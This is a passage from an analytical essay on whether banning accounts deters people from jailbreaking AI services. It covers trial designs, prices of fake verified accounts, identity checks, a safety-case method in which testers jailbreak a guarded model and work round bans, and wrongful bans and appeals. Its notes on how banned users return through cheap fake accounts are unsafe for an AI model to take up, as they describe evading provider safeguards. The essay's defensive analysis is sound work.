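Given how many accounts Anthropic bans, a large provider could probably find several thousand suitable cases, even if only a small share involve jailbreaking.

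Even with a larger sample, the provider could mistake better hiding for deterrence, because people under the stronger threat might take more care to conceal their return. Suppose 30 percent of both groups came back, and the provider recognised 50 percent of the returning accounts in the group under the weaker threat but only 45 percent in the other. It would record return rates of 15 and 13.5 percent, the same figures it would see if the stronger threat had worked. The provider could check whether it took longer to recognise returning accounts in the group under the stronger threat, which would be a sign of better hiding. It would also need help from other companies to find out whether people had stopped or had only moved to a competitor.

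### A trial of general deterrence

To measure general deterrence, the provider would have to change what people believe about bans while enforcing its rules the same way for everyone. It might publish regular reports on bans for jailbreaking, or show users a notice about them. Randomly choosing which users see the notice would not work well, because anyone who saw it could post it on a forum. The comparison group would then read it too, and the difference between the groups would shrink even if the notice was effective.

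The provider could instead choose whole regions or online communities at random, much as the British adverts reached one country and not another. Groups that speak different languages would be especially useful. The FBI's seizures in December 2018 had no significant effect on attacks in France, possibly because French speakers had their own booters and did not follow English-language news.

Randomising whole communities requires more people, because members of a community influence one another and so provide less independent evidence. The usual correction multiplies the sample by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of people in each community and ρ measures how alike they are. With 200 people per community and a ρ of only 0.02, the provider would need almost five times as many people. Each group would grow from 3,550 people to about 17,700, spread over almost 90 communities.

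Few providers could find that many separate communities. They could learn more from a smaller number by starting the publicity in each on a different, randomly chosen date. Each community would then serve as a comparison for the others until its own publicity began, and a school holiday or a new model would be less likely to distort the result. The provider should count only attempts by people it has never banned, and keep counting after the publicity ends, since the effect of the British adverts did not last.

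### The ethics of withholding bans

A trial that leaves some offenders unbanned could let them hurt other people. Horta Ribeiro, Cheng and West cite this as a reason social media companies find it hard to run experiments on moderation, and add that malicious users could exploit the randomness. A provider should therefore exclude from the trial anyone who seems to be seeking a weapon, planning violence or sexually exploiting children, and ban those people as usual. It should also keep its filters running for everyone in the trial, and decide in advance how much additional misuse would make it end the trial.

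The trial could also be unfair to the people who get the harsher penalty. A provider is most likely to be wrong about borderline cases, and some of these users will be researchers or novelists. They should be able to appeal as usual, and a successful appeal should end the penalty immediately.

Informed consent is harder to arrange. Telling users that chance would decide their penalty would change the beliefs the provider was trying to measure, and might encourage some people to take the risk. An independent ethics committee could approve the trial on users' behalf, and the provider could publish the design and results afterwards.

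A provider can make some comparisons without withholding any ban it would otherwise have imposed. Suppose 1,000 equally serious cases are waiting for review and staff can handle only 500 this month. If the provider picks the 500 by lottery, the rest wait no longer on average than they would have anyway, and they form a comparison group for that month. A provider that already bans accounts above a fixed risk score could also compare people just above and just below the cutoff, as the Facebook study did. This would add no risk, but the result would apply only to people near the cutoff, and the most dangerous jailbreakers are probably far above it.

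## What it costs a banned user to return

A banned attacker loses access to the service only until they replace the account. If someone values a year of access at $500 but can open an equally good account for $5 and half an hour's work, they lose the $5, the half-hour and whatever remained of the old subscription. The loss from a ban (L) is therefore roughly the cost of replacing the account or the value of the lost access, whichever is lower. For most attackers, the replacement cost is lower. In the earlier example, with a gain of $30 and a 40 percent chance of detection, the loss from a ban had to exceed $75 before beliefs about enforcement mattered.

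### The price of a new account

Many online services send a code to a new user's phone, on the assumption that few people have many phone numbers. Sellers charge to get fake accounts past this check, and the University of Cambridge's *Price of a bot army revealed across hundreds of online platforms* introduced an index of their prices per account. The underlying study, *Mapping the online manipulation economy* (2025), covers more than 500 platforms and 197 countries. The country averages below are for the year to July 2025.

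| Country | Average price | Platform | Average price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Japan | $4.93 | WhatsApp | $1.02 |
| Australia | $3.24 | Telegram | $0.89 |
| United States | $0.26 | Amazon | $0.12 |
| United Kingdom | $0.10 | X | $0.10 |
| Russia | $0.08 | Meta | $0.08 |

Some of these purchases fail. When the researchers tried to verify US Facebook accounts, one large seller's service worked 21 percent of the time and another's more than 90 percent. If every failure cost the full 26 cents, a successful verification from the first seller would cost about $1.24, still far below $75.

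The researchers attribute the high prices in Japan and Australia to the cost of SIM cards and to photo ID rules, so regulation can make fake accounts more expensive. But one country's rules do little to protect a service that accepts users from everywhere. Demand also raises prices, though only modestly in the cases they studied. Before national elections, prices rose by an average of 12 percent for Telegram accounts and 15 percent for WhatsApp accounts.

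These prices are for social media and shopping accounts, and AI services may differ. For example, people can generally open an account and use ChatGPT without a phone number, according to OpenAI's *What does phone verification look like?*. But OpenAI requires a phone check for a developer's first API key, and sometimes for Codex, its coding tool.

A provider could try to raise the price of fake accounts by closing them in bulk. Twitter tried this in 2013 with help from Thomas, McCoy and colleagues, who describe the work in *Trafficking Fraudulent Accounts* (2013). The researchers had bought 121,027 accounts from 27 merchants over ten months, typically for $40 per thousand according to the RCMP, Canada's federal police. They used these purchases to identify other accounts from the same merchants, and Twitter disabled an estimated 95 percent of them, including many not yet sold.

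Immediately afterwards, 90 percent of the accounts the researchers bought arrived already suspended. For a buyer who got no refunds, that would have raised the cost of a working account from four cents to 40 cents. Within two weeks the merchants were selling working accounts again, and the researchers saw no appreciable increase in prices or delivery times.

This was one operation against one service, more than a decade ago, but it suggests that mass bans interrupt the supply of accounts only briefly if registering new ones stays easy. Checks at registration seem to affect prices more. Thomas and colleagues found that phone-verified Facebook and Gmail accounts cost up to 150 times as much as Twitter accounts without phone verification. At four cents for a Twitter account, that is about $6.

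### Identity checks

A passport is much harder to replace than a phone number. By April 2026, Anthropic was asking some Claude users for identity documents, according to a copy of its help page in Diffchecker's *April 13 -> June 21 Anthropic ID Verification Updates*. The current version, Anthropic's *Identity verification on Claude*, also covers businesses. Individuals need a physical, government-issued photo ID and may have to take a live selfie. The check applies to "a few use cases", such as access to certain capabilities. Anthropic has not said what share of users will face it, according to ID Tech Wire's *Anthropic Adds ID Verification for Claude Capabilities via Persona*.

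Anthropic also uses the check on a small subset of users whose accounts it has flagged but not banned, according to a spokesperson cited in SC Media's *Anthropic updates privacy policy to require government ID for some users* (2026). The article gives no figures. The check lets these users appeal instead of losing their accounts. It could also make returning after a later ban harder, because Anthropic would know whose account it was closing.

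OpenAI requires identity or business verification for some products and models. Under OpenAI's *API Organization Verification*, one person can verify only one account or organisation, and trying to verify more may lead to a block. This limit resembles the single, irreplaceable pseudonym that Friedman and Resnick proposed, except that OpenAI learns the person's name. If the limit still applies after a ban, a banned user could not get verified access again. They might still get ordinary access, since people who fail the check keep the access they already had. OpenAI also occasionally asks users for a government ID to confirm their eligibility and, according to its *Why am I being asked to verify my identity?*, makes no exceptions.

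OpenAI applies the strictest of these checks to the capabilities it restricts most. Its Trusted Access for Cyber programme gives vetted security researchers access that ordinary accounts lack. Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access* reports that individual members must pass a government ID check and, since September 2026, log in with a credential tied to a physical device. The device requirement makes accounts harder to steal, which matters because attackers who use other people's accounts lose almost nothing when those accounts are banned.

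Google's practice is less clear. In *Request for manual review*, a thread on its developer forum, someone replying told a user who had lost Gemini API access to complete phone verification and turn on two-step login before trying again.

Checks like these can greatly change the decision for the people they cover. Suppose a security researcher would lose $5,000 worth of restricted access in a ban and could not verify a second time. With the same $30 gain and 40 percent chance of detection, the researcher would hold back even if they thought detection had only a 2 percent chance of leading to a ban. Recent research also suggests that such checks matter. *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse* (Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues, 2025) tests user-level defences that assume a stable account identifier, and *Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities* (Sun, Zhao and colleagues, 2026)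 concludes that effective defence needs something like reliable account linkage or a cost for each new identity.

### What the checks cost everyone else

Identity checks also burden people who have never broken a rule. According to Anthropic's April page, a check typically took less than five minutes. On a hypothetical service with a million users, 1,000 of them attackers, checking everyone at five minutes each would take the honest users about 83,000 hours. If 1 percent of those honest users had no acceptable document, the service would shut out almost 10,000 of them to hinder 1,000 attackers. Checking only the 10,000 most suspicious accounts would take about 830 hours and shut out around 100 people, but it would miss every attacker outside that group.

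Identity checks also raise privacy concerns. Users can't change their face after a leak as they could a password, and someone who asks a chatbot about an illness may not want a passport attached to the conversation. Anthropic leaves the images with Persona, the outside company that runs the checks, and can view them there when needed, such as to review an appeal. It promises not to train models on the data, and to share it only with its fraud-prevention partners unless the law requires more. These limits reduce the risk but don't eliminate it. SC Media notes that users have criticised Persona's data retention policies, and ID Tech Wire cites a US Government Accountability Office warning about the concentration of identity data at such vendors.

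Some people with valid documents still can't get in. In October 2026, Meduza's *Claude users say their accounts were banned after verification* reported complaints from Russian citizens who said that Anthropic had banned them immediately after they uploaded their passports. One lived in New Zealand, where Claude is officially available. Anthropic had not commented, and its published policy restricts access by location, not nationality. In *Paid ChatGPT Plus user blocked from Codex by mandatory phone verification*, a customer with a Chinese phone number complained that OpenAI's phone check left them to find a foreign SIM card or pay a verification service. Pushing paying customers toward sellers of fake verifications partly defeats the purpose of the check.

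Identity checks are much easier to justify for a few dangerous capabilities than for a whole service, because fewer honest people have to take them and those who pass have more to lose from a ban. But if only those capabilities require a check, a banned user can easily return to the ordinary service, which then has to rely mainly on its filters.

### A ban measured in hours

Getting a new account takes attackers time as well as money, and Clymer and colleagues built their safety case around time. A safety case is a structured argument that a system's risks are acceptably low. This one covers a hypothetical AI assistant that could help a novice cause large-scale harm. They define a novice as someone with little relevant experience and less than $30,000, and count an effort as an attempt only if the novice spends more than two weeks on it.

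The developer in the example can suspend accounts that repeatedly make suspicious requests, then warn the users and ban them if they continue. It also checks identities to make it harder for banned users to open new accounts. It takes several steps to find out how much these and other safeguards slow an attacker down.

Experts write a set of harmful requests that represent what a novice would need. Testers then try to get the guarded model to fulfil them. The developer grades each answer from 0 (no help) to 1 (as helpful as the model would be without safeguards). The developer also records how many requests each tester gets fulfilled and how long that takes.

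The developer tells testers about each ban it would have imposed and adds time to their totals, which gives them a reason to avoid bans, as real attackers would. It avoids real bans because they would leave testers less time to look for jailbreaks and make the results vary more.

A separate "ban evaluation" determines how much time to add. A second group of testers tries to get back in despite the identity checks, and experts adjust the result for illegal methods that the testers cannot use. The developer needs to run this evaluation only once for each set of identity checks.

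Suppose a tester spends 80 hours getting the requests fulfilled and would have been banned 20 times. If each return takes an estimated 6 hours, based on the ban evaluation, the bans add 20 × 6 = 120 hours, for a total of 200 hours.

The developer next estimates how many attackers would put up with this. Suppose the harmful project would take 300 hours with an unguarded model, and experts expect 100 attempts a year. They think 40 of these attackers would be willing to spend 300 hours, 25 would spend 380, and 10 would spend 500.

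| Safeguards | Hours needed | Attackers who persist |
|---|---|---|
| None | 300 | 40 |
| Everything except bans | 380 | 25 |
| Everything, with 6 hours lost per ban | 500 | 10 |
| Everything, with 15 minutes lost per ban | 385 | About 24 |

The last row shows that the effect of bans depends heavily on the market for accounts. If attackers can buy a replacement in 15 minutes, 20 bans delay them by only five hours and stop hardly anyone. A novice with thousands of dollars could easily afford the replacements. Clymer and colleagues allow for this by giving their testers a cash budget and access to whatever black markets a real novice could use.

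Their full model replaces the fixed number of hours with a chance of success that rises with time. The expected damage in a year is

R = a × D × P

where a is the number of attempts, D is the damage from a successful one, and P is the chance that an attempt succeeds, averaged over how long different attackers are willing to spend. The developer calculates R with the guarded assistant and again with no assistant at all, and the difference is the risk that the assistant adds.

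Bans lower P in this formula but leave a unchanged, because the model assumes a fixed number of attempts per year. It therefore ignores any attackers who are deterred by hearing about the bans. If the news persuaded half of the 100 attackers never to start, and the rest were as persistent as before, five would finish, but the model would still predict ten. This omission is sensible for a safety case, since ignoring deterrence makes the assistant look more dangerous than it is. But a developer could not use the model to decide whether to publicise its bans, because in the model a ban adds the same number of hours whether or not it is publicised.

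The fixed number is a less cautious assumption for jailbreaks. Clymer and colleagues also simulate the release of a jailbreak that works on any request, and assume that the release does not change the rate of attempts. If a well-known jailbreak attracted people who would not otherwise have tried, as it might, the simulation would underestimate the risk.

A ban can also set an attacker back by more than the time it takes to get a new account. The hypothetical developer updates its safeguards every 24 hours to block jailbreaks it has discovered, so an attacker who takes two days to get a new account may find that their method no longer works and have to look for another.

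### Substitutes and shared information

A ban can't cost an attacker more than switching to the next best alternative, however difficult the provider makes it to return. Suppose an attacker gets $40 worth of use a month from the service that bans them and would get $35 worth from a rival at the same price. Even a permanent ban then costs them only $5 a month, or $60 over a year. That is less than the $75 in the earlier example, so no reputation for strictness would deter them.

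How good the alternatives are depends on the task. Brown and colleagues found that internet searches and open-weight models without safeguards were enough for most tasks in existing safety tests, so L is close to zero for tasks like these. The researchers had to generate 4,800 candidate questions to get 50 in biology that strong models could answer, safety-trained models refused and weak models usually got wrong. Today's open-weight models are better than the ones they used and would probably leave fewer such questions. For the hardest tasks, though, an attacker may need a leading closed model, so a ban sets attackers back most in some of the cases where deterrence would be most valuable. Even then, the loss is limited for anyone prepared to wait, if open-weight models remain less than a year behind.

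Switching to a rival provider can be even easier. Brown and colleagues put their 50 biology questions to several companies' models without any jailbreak. GPT-5 answered correctly about 1 percent of the time, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro 65 percent, and o3-mini, an older OpenAI model, 78 percent. Newer models have since replaced these, but at the time, a user banned for jailbreaking one model might not have needed a jailbreak for another.

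Providers could close this gap by telling one another whom they have banned. The main channel for this is the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members are Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, according to testimony by its director, Meserole (2026). The members signed an information-sharing agreement in March 2025. The Forum's *FMF Information Sharing* lists "potential threat actors" among the subjects the agreement can cover. The information members are known to have exchanged is mostly technical. The Forum's *Progress Update* mentions security vulnerabilities, collections of jailbreaks and safety protocols.

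The Frontier Model Forum's *Privacy Notice* is the clearest sign that its members may also share information about individuals. It says that most of what they share does not relate to individuals, but "in limited circumstances" it may include online identifiers, prompts and the times of suspected misuse. OpenAI and Anthropic have also credited each other with tips, so some banned users probably come to a second provider's attention. This sharing falls well short of a common ban list, and there is no public evidence that one exists.

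A common list would also need a way to recognise people. An online identifier is of little use once the person has a new one. A passport would work better, but Anthropic has promised to share identity data only with the user and its fraud-prevention partners. If the data were shared more widely, a single mistake could shut an innocent person out of six companies' models. Attackers could also still use providers outside the Forum. If one of those offered a model nearly as good, L would stay low even if all six members enforced every ban together.

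## Wrongful bans and what they cost

A provider that searches for rare offenders among very many users will ban many people who did not break the rules, even if its detection is accurate. Measures that make bans harder to escape also make these wrongful bans harder to undo.

Suppose a service has 100 million users, of whom 100,000 (0.1 percent) are serial offenders. Its software flags 80 percent of the offenders and 0.1 percent of everyone else, and the provider bans everyone flagged. That means 80,000 correct bans and 99,900 wrongful ones. More than half of the bans are mistakes, even though the software flags only one in every 1,000 honest users. Cutting that rate to 0.01 percent would still leave 9,990 wrongful bans, or about one ban in nine.

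If π is the offenders' share of all users, s the share of offenders the software catches and f the share of honest users it wrongly flags, the share of bans that are wrongful is

(1 − π)f / (πs + (1 − π)f)

The share of bans that are wrongful rises as offenders become rarer. If 0.01 percent of users were offenders, even the better software would ban about 10,000 people wrongly and 8,000 correctly.

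These figures are for a single check. If the provider ran the better software every month and its errors were independent from month to month, it would wrongly ban about 120,000 people in a year. The real total would probably be lower, because software tends to misclassify the same kinds of people each time, but those people would then receive most of the wrongful bans.

### Anthropic's appeals

Between July and December 2025, Anthropic received 52,000 appeals and reversed 1,700 bans. According to its earlier figures, it had reversed about the same share of its bans in late 2024 and in the first half of 2025. In the first half of 2026, it reversed 42,000 bans, about 25 times as many as in the previous six months, while the number of bans it issued rose only eightfold.

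| Period | Appeals | Bans reversed | Share of appeals | Share of bans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| July–December 2024 | 36,000 | 1,500 | 4.2% | 0.14% |
| January–June 2025 | 35,000 | 1,000 | 2.9% | 0.14% |
| July–December 2025 | 52,000 | 1,700 | 3.3% | 0.12% |
| January–June 2026 | 398,000 | 42,000 | 10.6% | 0.37% |

There were about 3.5 appeals for every 100 bans in each of the last two periods, so the jump in reversals did not come from people appealing more readily. Anthropic may have made more mistakes as it banned more accounts, or its reviewers may have become more willing to admit them. The increase in bans may also have come from a type of ban that is easier to disprove.

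These percentages don't measure the rate of wrongful bans. Many people with a good case never appeal, perhaps because they can open another account or switch to a competitor. Reviewers can also reject an honest user's appeal or let a guilty user back in. Some appeals may concern bans from an earlier period, since someone banned in June may not appeal until July.

The true number of wrongful bans could be several times the number of reversals. If every wrongly banned user appealed in early 2026 and reviewers were always right, there would have been 42,000 wrongful bans, the same as the number of reversals. If only a quarter appealed and reviewers recognised half of those as innocent, there would have been 336,000, or about 3 percent of all bans.

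A provider could get a better estimate by having experienced reviewers re-examine a random sample of bans, whether or not anyone had appealed. If they found 30 mistakes in 1,000 cases, the estimated error rate would be 3 percent, give or take about one percentage point.

Anthropic's report under European Union law offers little information about wrongful bans. It covers May to December 2025, and its overview has no counts of bans or appeals. Anthropic says the EU's reporting templates do not always suit a service like Claude.ai.

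### Who gets banned by mistake

Security researchers are especially at risk of wrongful bans because their work can look just like an attack. Reverse engineering, for example, means taking software apart to work out how it operates. Someone may do this to remove adverts from their own television, or to find a flaw that lets them break into other people's.

In October 2026, OpenAI banned a researcher known as log4j for "cyber abuse". *禁令解封！* (2026), published by the Chinese news site ifeng (凤凰网), reports that log4j had described reverse engineering the software of their own Samsung television two days earlier, and lost about $500 in credit along with the account. Eleven days after the ban, OpenAI restored the account, apologised and acknowledged that it had closed the account incorrectly. Its email did not mention reverse engineering, so other researchers could not tell from it what was safe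 to do.

Koebler (2026), in *'Reverse Engineer Anything'*, found that other people doing similar work with OpenAI's Codex had received warnings or lost some of their access. Tarun Gogineni, an OpenAI engineer, replied that Codex users were free to reverse engineer things and that the blocks were "mostly accidental", the result of "difficult decision boundaries". This explanation is plausible, since moving the boundary to block fewer researchers would also block fewer attackers.

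A ban on a whole organisation punishes colleagues who had nothing to do with the offence. In April 2026, Anthropic shut more than 60 accounts at Belo, an Argentine financial technology company. According to NDTV's *Anthropic's Claude Shut Down Firm Without Explanation*, staff lost their conversation histories and the connections they had built between Claude and their other software. Anthropic said by email that its team had reviewed and confirmed the automated signals. Pato Molina, Belo's chief technology officer, later wrote that the ban had apparently been a false positive.

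Belo got its access back after 15 hours. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic nuked a company's access to Claude* (2026) notes that Anthropic may have restored it because of the public outcry. Molina had posted about the ban on X, where other users complained that their own appeals had gone unanswered for months. The agricultural technology company that lost about 70 accounts was still waiting after a day and a half. In *Anthropic bans orgs without warning*, an employee of the company says its separate developer account kept working and received a renewal bill, but its administrators could no longer log in to check what they were paying for.

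Banning a whole organisation for one person's behaviour catches many innocent people, even when detection is perfect. If one user in 1,000 is an offender, about 7 percent of companies with 70 users will have at least one offender. One argument for such bans is that an employer who could lose every account will supervise its staff more closely. But the employer has to know what to look for, and neither of these companies knew what it had supposedly done.

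The same arithmetic applies to people who share a network, such as students at a university. At the same rate of one in 1,000, a network with 1,000 users has a 63 percent chance of containing at least one offender. A shared network is therefore very weak evidence that two accounts belong to the same person, and a provider that linked accounts on that basis would ban many people for what other users on their network did.

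Some bans are hard to classify. The Russian citizens who lost access after showing their passports may have broken no rule, but Anthropic has not explained the bans. Meduza quotes an email to a user in Georgia which, like the email to Belo, mentioned automated signals that Anthropic's team had reviewed. Anthropic later restored Belo's accounts, so the mention of a review is not strong evidence that a ban was correct. *I was banned from Claude for scaffolding a CLAUDE.md file* describes a user who paid €220 a month and learned of the ban from an error message about a disabled "organization". The user guesses that the cause was setting up a file of instructions for Claude.

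People can also lose an account because of what a hacker did with it. *Meta's AI moderation is wrongly banning accounts* (Constantin, 2026) describes how Meta deleted the accounts of Athenia Rodney, who runs a Juneteenth organisation in New York, over alleged child exploitation material. Hackers had taken over the accounts. Rodney sent identity documents and complained to a US regulator, but made no progress until the *New York Times* intervened.

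Most of these people had an audience or found a journalist. Someone with neither may wait longer, so the waits of 15 hours and 11 days in the best-documented AI cases may not be typical.

### Europe's rules on reasons and appeals

The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Services Act* (2022) gives some banned users a right to an explanation and an appeal. Its requirements depend on the type of service.

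| Article | Services it covers | Main requirement |
|---|---|---|
| 14 | All services that carry or store users' information | Explain moderation in the terms, and enforce them objectively and proportionately |
| 17 | Hosting services, which store information for users | Give specific reasons for closing an account, including the facts and any use of automation |
| 20 | Online platforms | Accept complaints free of charge, and do not decide them by software alone |
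| 21 | Online platforms | Let users take disputes to an independent body, whose decisions are not binding |
| 23 | Online platforms | Warn people who often post clearly illegal content, then suspend them for a reasonable time |

The Act defines an online platform as a service that stores information and also spreads it to the public at the user's request. Reddit does this, but a chatbot doesn't publish a user's private conversation. Articles 20, 21 and 23 therefore probably don't cover ordinary use of ChatGPT or Claude, though they might cover a feature for publishing conversations. Small companies are mostly exempt from these three articles. Where Article 20 applies, users have at least six months to complain, and the platform must reverse a decision if the complaint shows it was unfounded, according to the online copy of the Act in Prighter's *Chapter 3 (Art. 11 — 48)*.

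Article 17 is more likely to apply to chatbots, because the provider stores users' conversations. It covers bans based on information the user supplied, which could include a jailbreak prompt but perhaps not the user's location. If it applies, an email that mentions only "signals" would probably not comply, because the provider has to state the facts it relied on. Neither Argentina nor Georgia is in the EU, so Article 17 would not have helped the users there.

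Article 23's requirement to warn people first applies only to those who frequently provide clearly illegal content. Most jailbreak attempts break only the provider's terms, so even if the article covered chatbots, a provider could usually ban a jailbreaker without that warning.

On 31 August 2026, the European Commission announced that ChatGPT would face stricter rules as a search engine under the Digital Services Act (*Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*). OpenAI must assess and reduce the risks of ChatGPT's search function, submit to independent audits, give outsiders access to data and publish reports, according to *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* (Vermeulen and Lemoine, 2026). The additional duties take effect by the end of December 2026, according to *ChatGPT faces EU risk rules after declaring 159.1 million users* (Rijo,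 2026). An auditor might ask about wrongful bans, but none of these duties gives a banned user a right of appeal.

OpenAI and Anthropic already offer appeals, and OpenAI's *EU Digital Services Act (DSA)* presents its appeals as part of its compliance with the Act. A legal right to appeal would matter most if a company stopped offering appeals or ignored them. An account restored on appeal may also be disabled again. The Capitol Forum's *EU Rules Aimed to Help Users Fight Platform Censorship* describes an Instagram user named Ornelas, who earns 30 to 40 percent of her income directly or indirectly through the site. Instagram restored her account after a few hours, disabled it again, and restored it after another appeal.

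### How mistakes weaken deterrence

In an earlier example, a 5 percent chance of a wrongful ban reduced the expected cost of a jailbreak attempt from $40 to $30. More generally, let f now stand for the chance that a particular rule-abiding user gets banned anyway. If the provider bans everyone it detects, misuse adds only d − f to the risk. If it bans only some of them, the decision rule becomes

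g > (d × e − f) × L

The economist Ivan Png (1986) analysed the same problem for courts in *Optimal Subsidies and Damages in the Presence of Judicial Error*. Punishing people who obeyed the law weakens the incentive to obey it, just as letting offenders go does. It also discourages people from lawful activities that a court might mistakenly punish. Png proposed raising the penalty and subsidising the activity, so that the higher penalty would not drive away law-abiding people.

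Lando (2006), in *Does Wrongful Conviction Lower Deterrence?*, objected that some mistakes threaten the guilty and the innocent equally. Someone who might go to prison for a stranger's burglary faces that risk whether or not they commit one themselves, so the risk gives them no reason to do so. Garoupa and Rizzolli (2012) replied in *Wrongful Convictions Do Lower Deterrence* that when a court convicts the wrong person for a burglary, the real burglar goes free, which weakens deterrence.

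Both kinds of mistake occur with account bans. Png's analysis implies that following the rules gives a researcher little protection if a filter can't distinguish their prompts from an attacker's. Lando's objection applies if a provider bans someone for sharing a network with an attacker. Suppose each user has a 5 percent chance of such a ban, and an attempt carries a separate 20 percent chance of one. Someone who makes an attempt then has a total risk of 1 − 0.95 × 0.8, or 24 percent. The attempt adds 19 percentage points, so if a ban would cost the user $200, the attempt's expected cost is $38. That would deter someone with $35 to gain, but a cost of $30 would not. Garoupa and Rizzolli's reply is weaker here than in court, because a provider that bans a whole network usually bans the attacker too.

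At realistic error rates, wrongful bans weaken deterrence very little on average. In the opening example, an offender has an 80 percent chance of a ban and an honest user has a 0.1 percent chance, so misuse raises the chance of a ban by 79.9 percentage points. Even with 336,000 wrongful bans among 100 million honest users, an honest user's chance of a ban would be about 0.3 percent. The harm to the people wrongly banned is a much stronger reason to reduce mistakes than the loss of deterrence.

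Wrongful bans can have a large effect on groups whose work the software often misclassifies. Suppose security researchers have a 30 percent chance of a ban for legitimate work and a 40 percent chance for misuse, and a ban would cost them $200. Legitimate work then carries an expected loss of $60, and misuse adds only $20 to that. A researcher who would gain $50 from a legitimate project would drop it or take it elsewhere. Koebler found that people who reverse engineer devices were moving from the big companies' models to alternatives that could not lock them out, so the threat of a ban displaced legitimate work.

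People's estimates of f matter more than its true value, and those estimates may be far too high. Users who were wrongly banned have good reason to post about it, and guilty users can also claim to be innocent. Forum readers who can't tell them apart may conclude that providers ban people almost at random.

Some laboratory evidence suggests that wrongful bans could weaken deterrence more than missed violations do. *Judicial Errors and Crime Deterrence* (Rizzolli and Stanca, 2012) reports an experiment in which volunteers played a game where they could steal. The experiment varied how often the innocent were punished and the guilty were spared. Punishing the innocent weakened deterrence more than sparing the guilty did, although standard theory predicts that equal increases in the two errors do equal damage. However, the volunteers knew how likely each error was, which users of AI services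 don't.

Wrongful bans may also reduce how much people lose from later bans. After Belo's ban, Molina advised other companies not to depend on a single provider, and commenters quoted by Tom's Hardware recommended keeping a second AI service running. A company that follows this advice loses less from any ban, wrongful or justified, so its employees have less reason to fear a ban for misusing its account.

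### Alternatives to an immediate ban

A provider can reduce wrongful bans without giving up on enforcement. The next table shows the effect of having human reviewers check the 80,000 offenders and 99,900 honest users whom the first system flagged. The assumptions are that reviewers clear 90 percent of the honest users, mistakenly clear 10 percent of the offenders, and spend ten minutes on each case.

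| Response to a flag | Offenders banned | Honest users banned | Other costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate ban | 80,000 | 99,900 | Few |
| Ban after human review | 72,000 | 9,990 | 30,000 hours of work, and offenders keep access during the review |
| Suspension during human review | 72,000 | 9,990 | 30,000 hours of work, and every flagged honest user loses access for a time |
| Warning, then a ban after a second flag | Up to 64,000 | 100 to 50,000 | Offenders can continue until the second flag |

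Human review weakens deterrence only slightly. It lowers an offender's chance of a ban from 80 to 72 percent. Immediate bans deter an attacker with $30 to gain if a ban would cost them more than $37.50, and reviewed bans do so if it would cost them more than about $41.70. Review would therefore change the decision only for attackers whose loss falls between those two amounts.

If a wrongful ban costs an honest user $200 on average, reviewing every case saves users about $18 million, while the reviewers cost about $900,000 at $30 an hour. But the provider pays the reviewers and its users get most of the benefit, so it may do less review than would be best for everyone. Reviewers would also mistakenly clear the 8,000 offenders, but review is still worthwhile in this example unless those offenders would each do more than about $2,100 of harm on average. Someone trying to build a weapon could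 do far more harm than that, though someone trying to write a rude story would do far less.

Reviewers may be less accurate than this. Belo lost its accounts after what Anthropic described as a human check. A reviewer who sees only the signals that triggered the software may repeat its mistake. According to Constantin, Meta says its new moderation tools make 13 percent fewer mistakes than human staff and catch 10 percent more violations. Even so, a reviewer who is no more accurate than the software can be useful if they make different mistakes, because an honest user is then banned only if both get the case wrong. For the same reason, someone other than the first reviewer should decide the appeal.

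Suspending an account during the review stops a dangerous user immediately, but it also hurts honest users who need the service that day, as when Belo lost access to Claude for 15 hours. A provider could reserve immediate suspension for the most serious suspicions and let other users keep working until a reviewer has looked at their case. If the account belongs to a company, the provider could suspend only the employee under suspicion and tell the company's administrators why.

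A temporary suspension harms an honest user much less than a permanent ban does, but like other mild penalties, it deters few people unless they expect another violation to lead to a permanent ban.

How much warnings reduce wrongful bans depends on whether the software flags the same honest users again. If its errors were independent, only about 100 honest users would be flagged twice. But a security researcher who set off the filter last month will probably do similar work this month. If half of the honest users flagged once were flagged again, almost 50,000 would lose their accounts. A warning should therefore be specific enough that an honest user can explain the problem or avoid it. As described earlier, warnings also let attackers try without risk until one arrives. The table's figure of 64,000 offenders is calculated as if nobody heeds the warning, and any who do would reduce both misuse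 and the number of bans.

Instead of banning a user, a provider can openly send the user's flagged requests to an older model, as Anthropic promised to do in the Fable case that Quiroz-Gutierrez covered. A user flagged by mistake would get a weaker answer but keep their account and history. An attacker would also keep their account, so this works best where the older model can't do much harm.

For groups with a high risk of wrongful bans, a provider can follow Png's remedy more closely. Vetted access for security researchers makes legitimate work safer and gives the researchers more to lose through misuse. Prompt refunds and extra credit after a wrongful ban would compensate honest users without reducing the penalty for correctly banned users. They would also give the provider a financial reason to make fewer mistakes.
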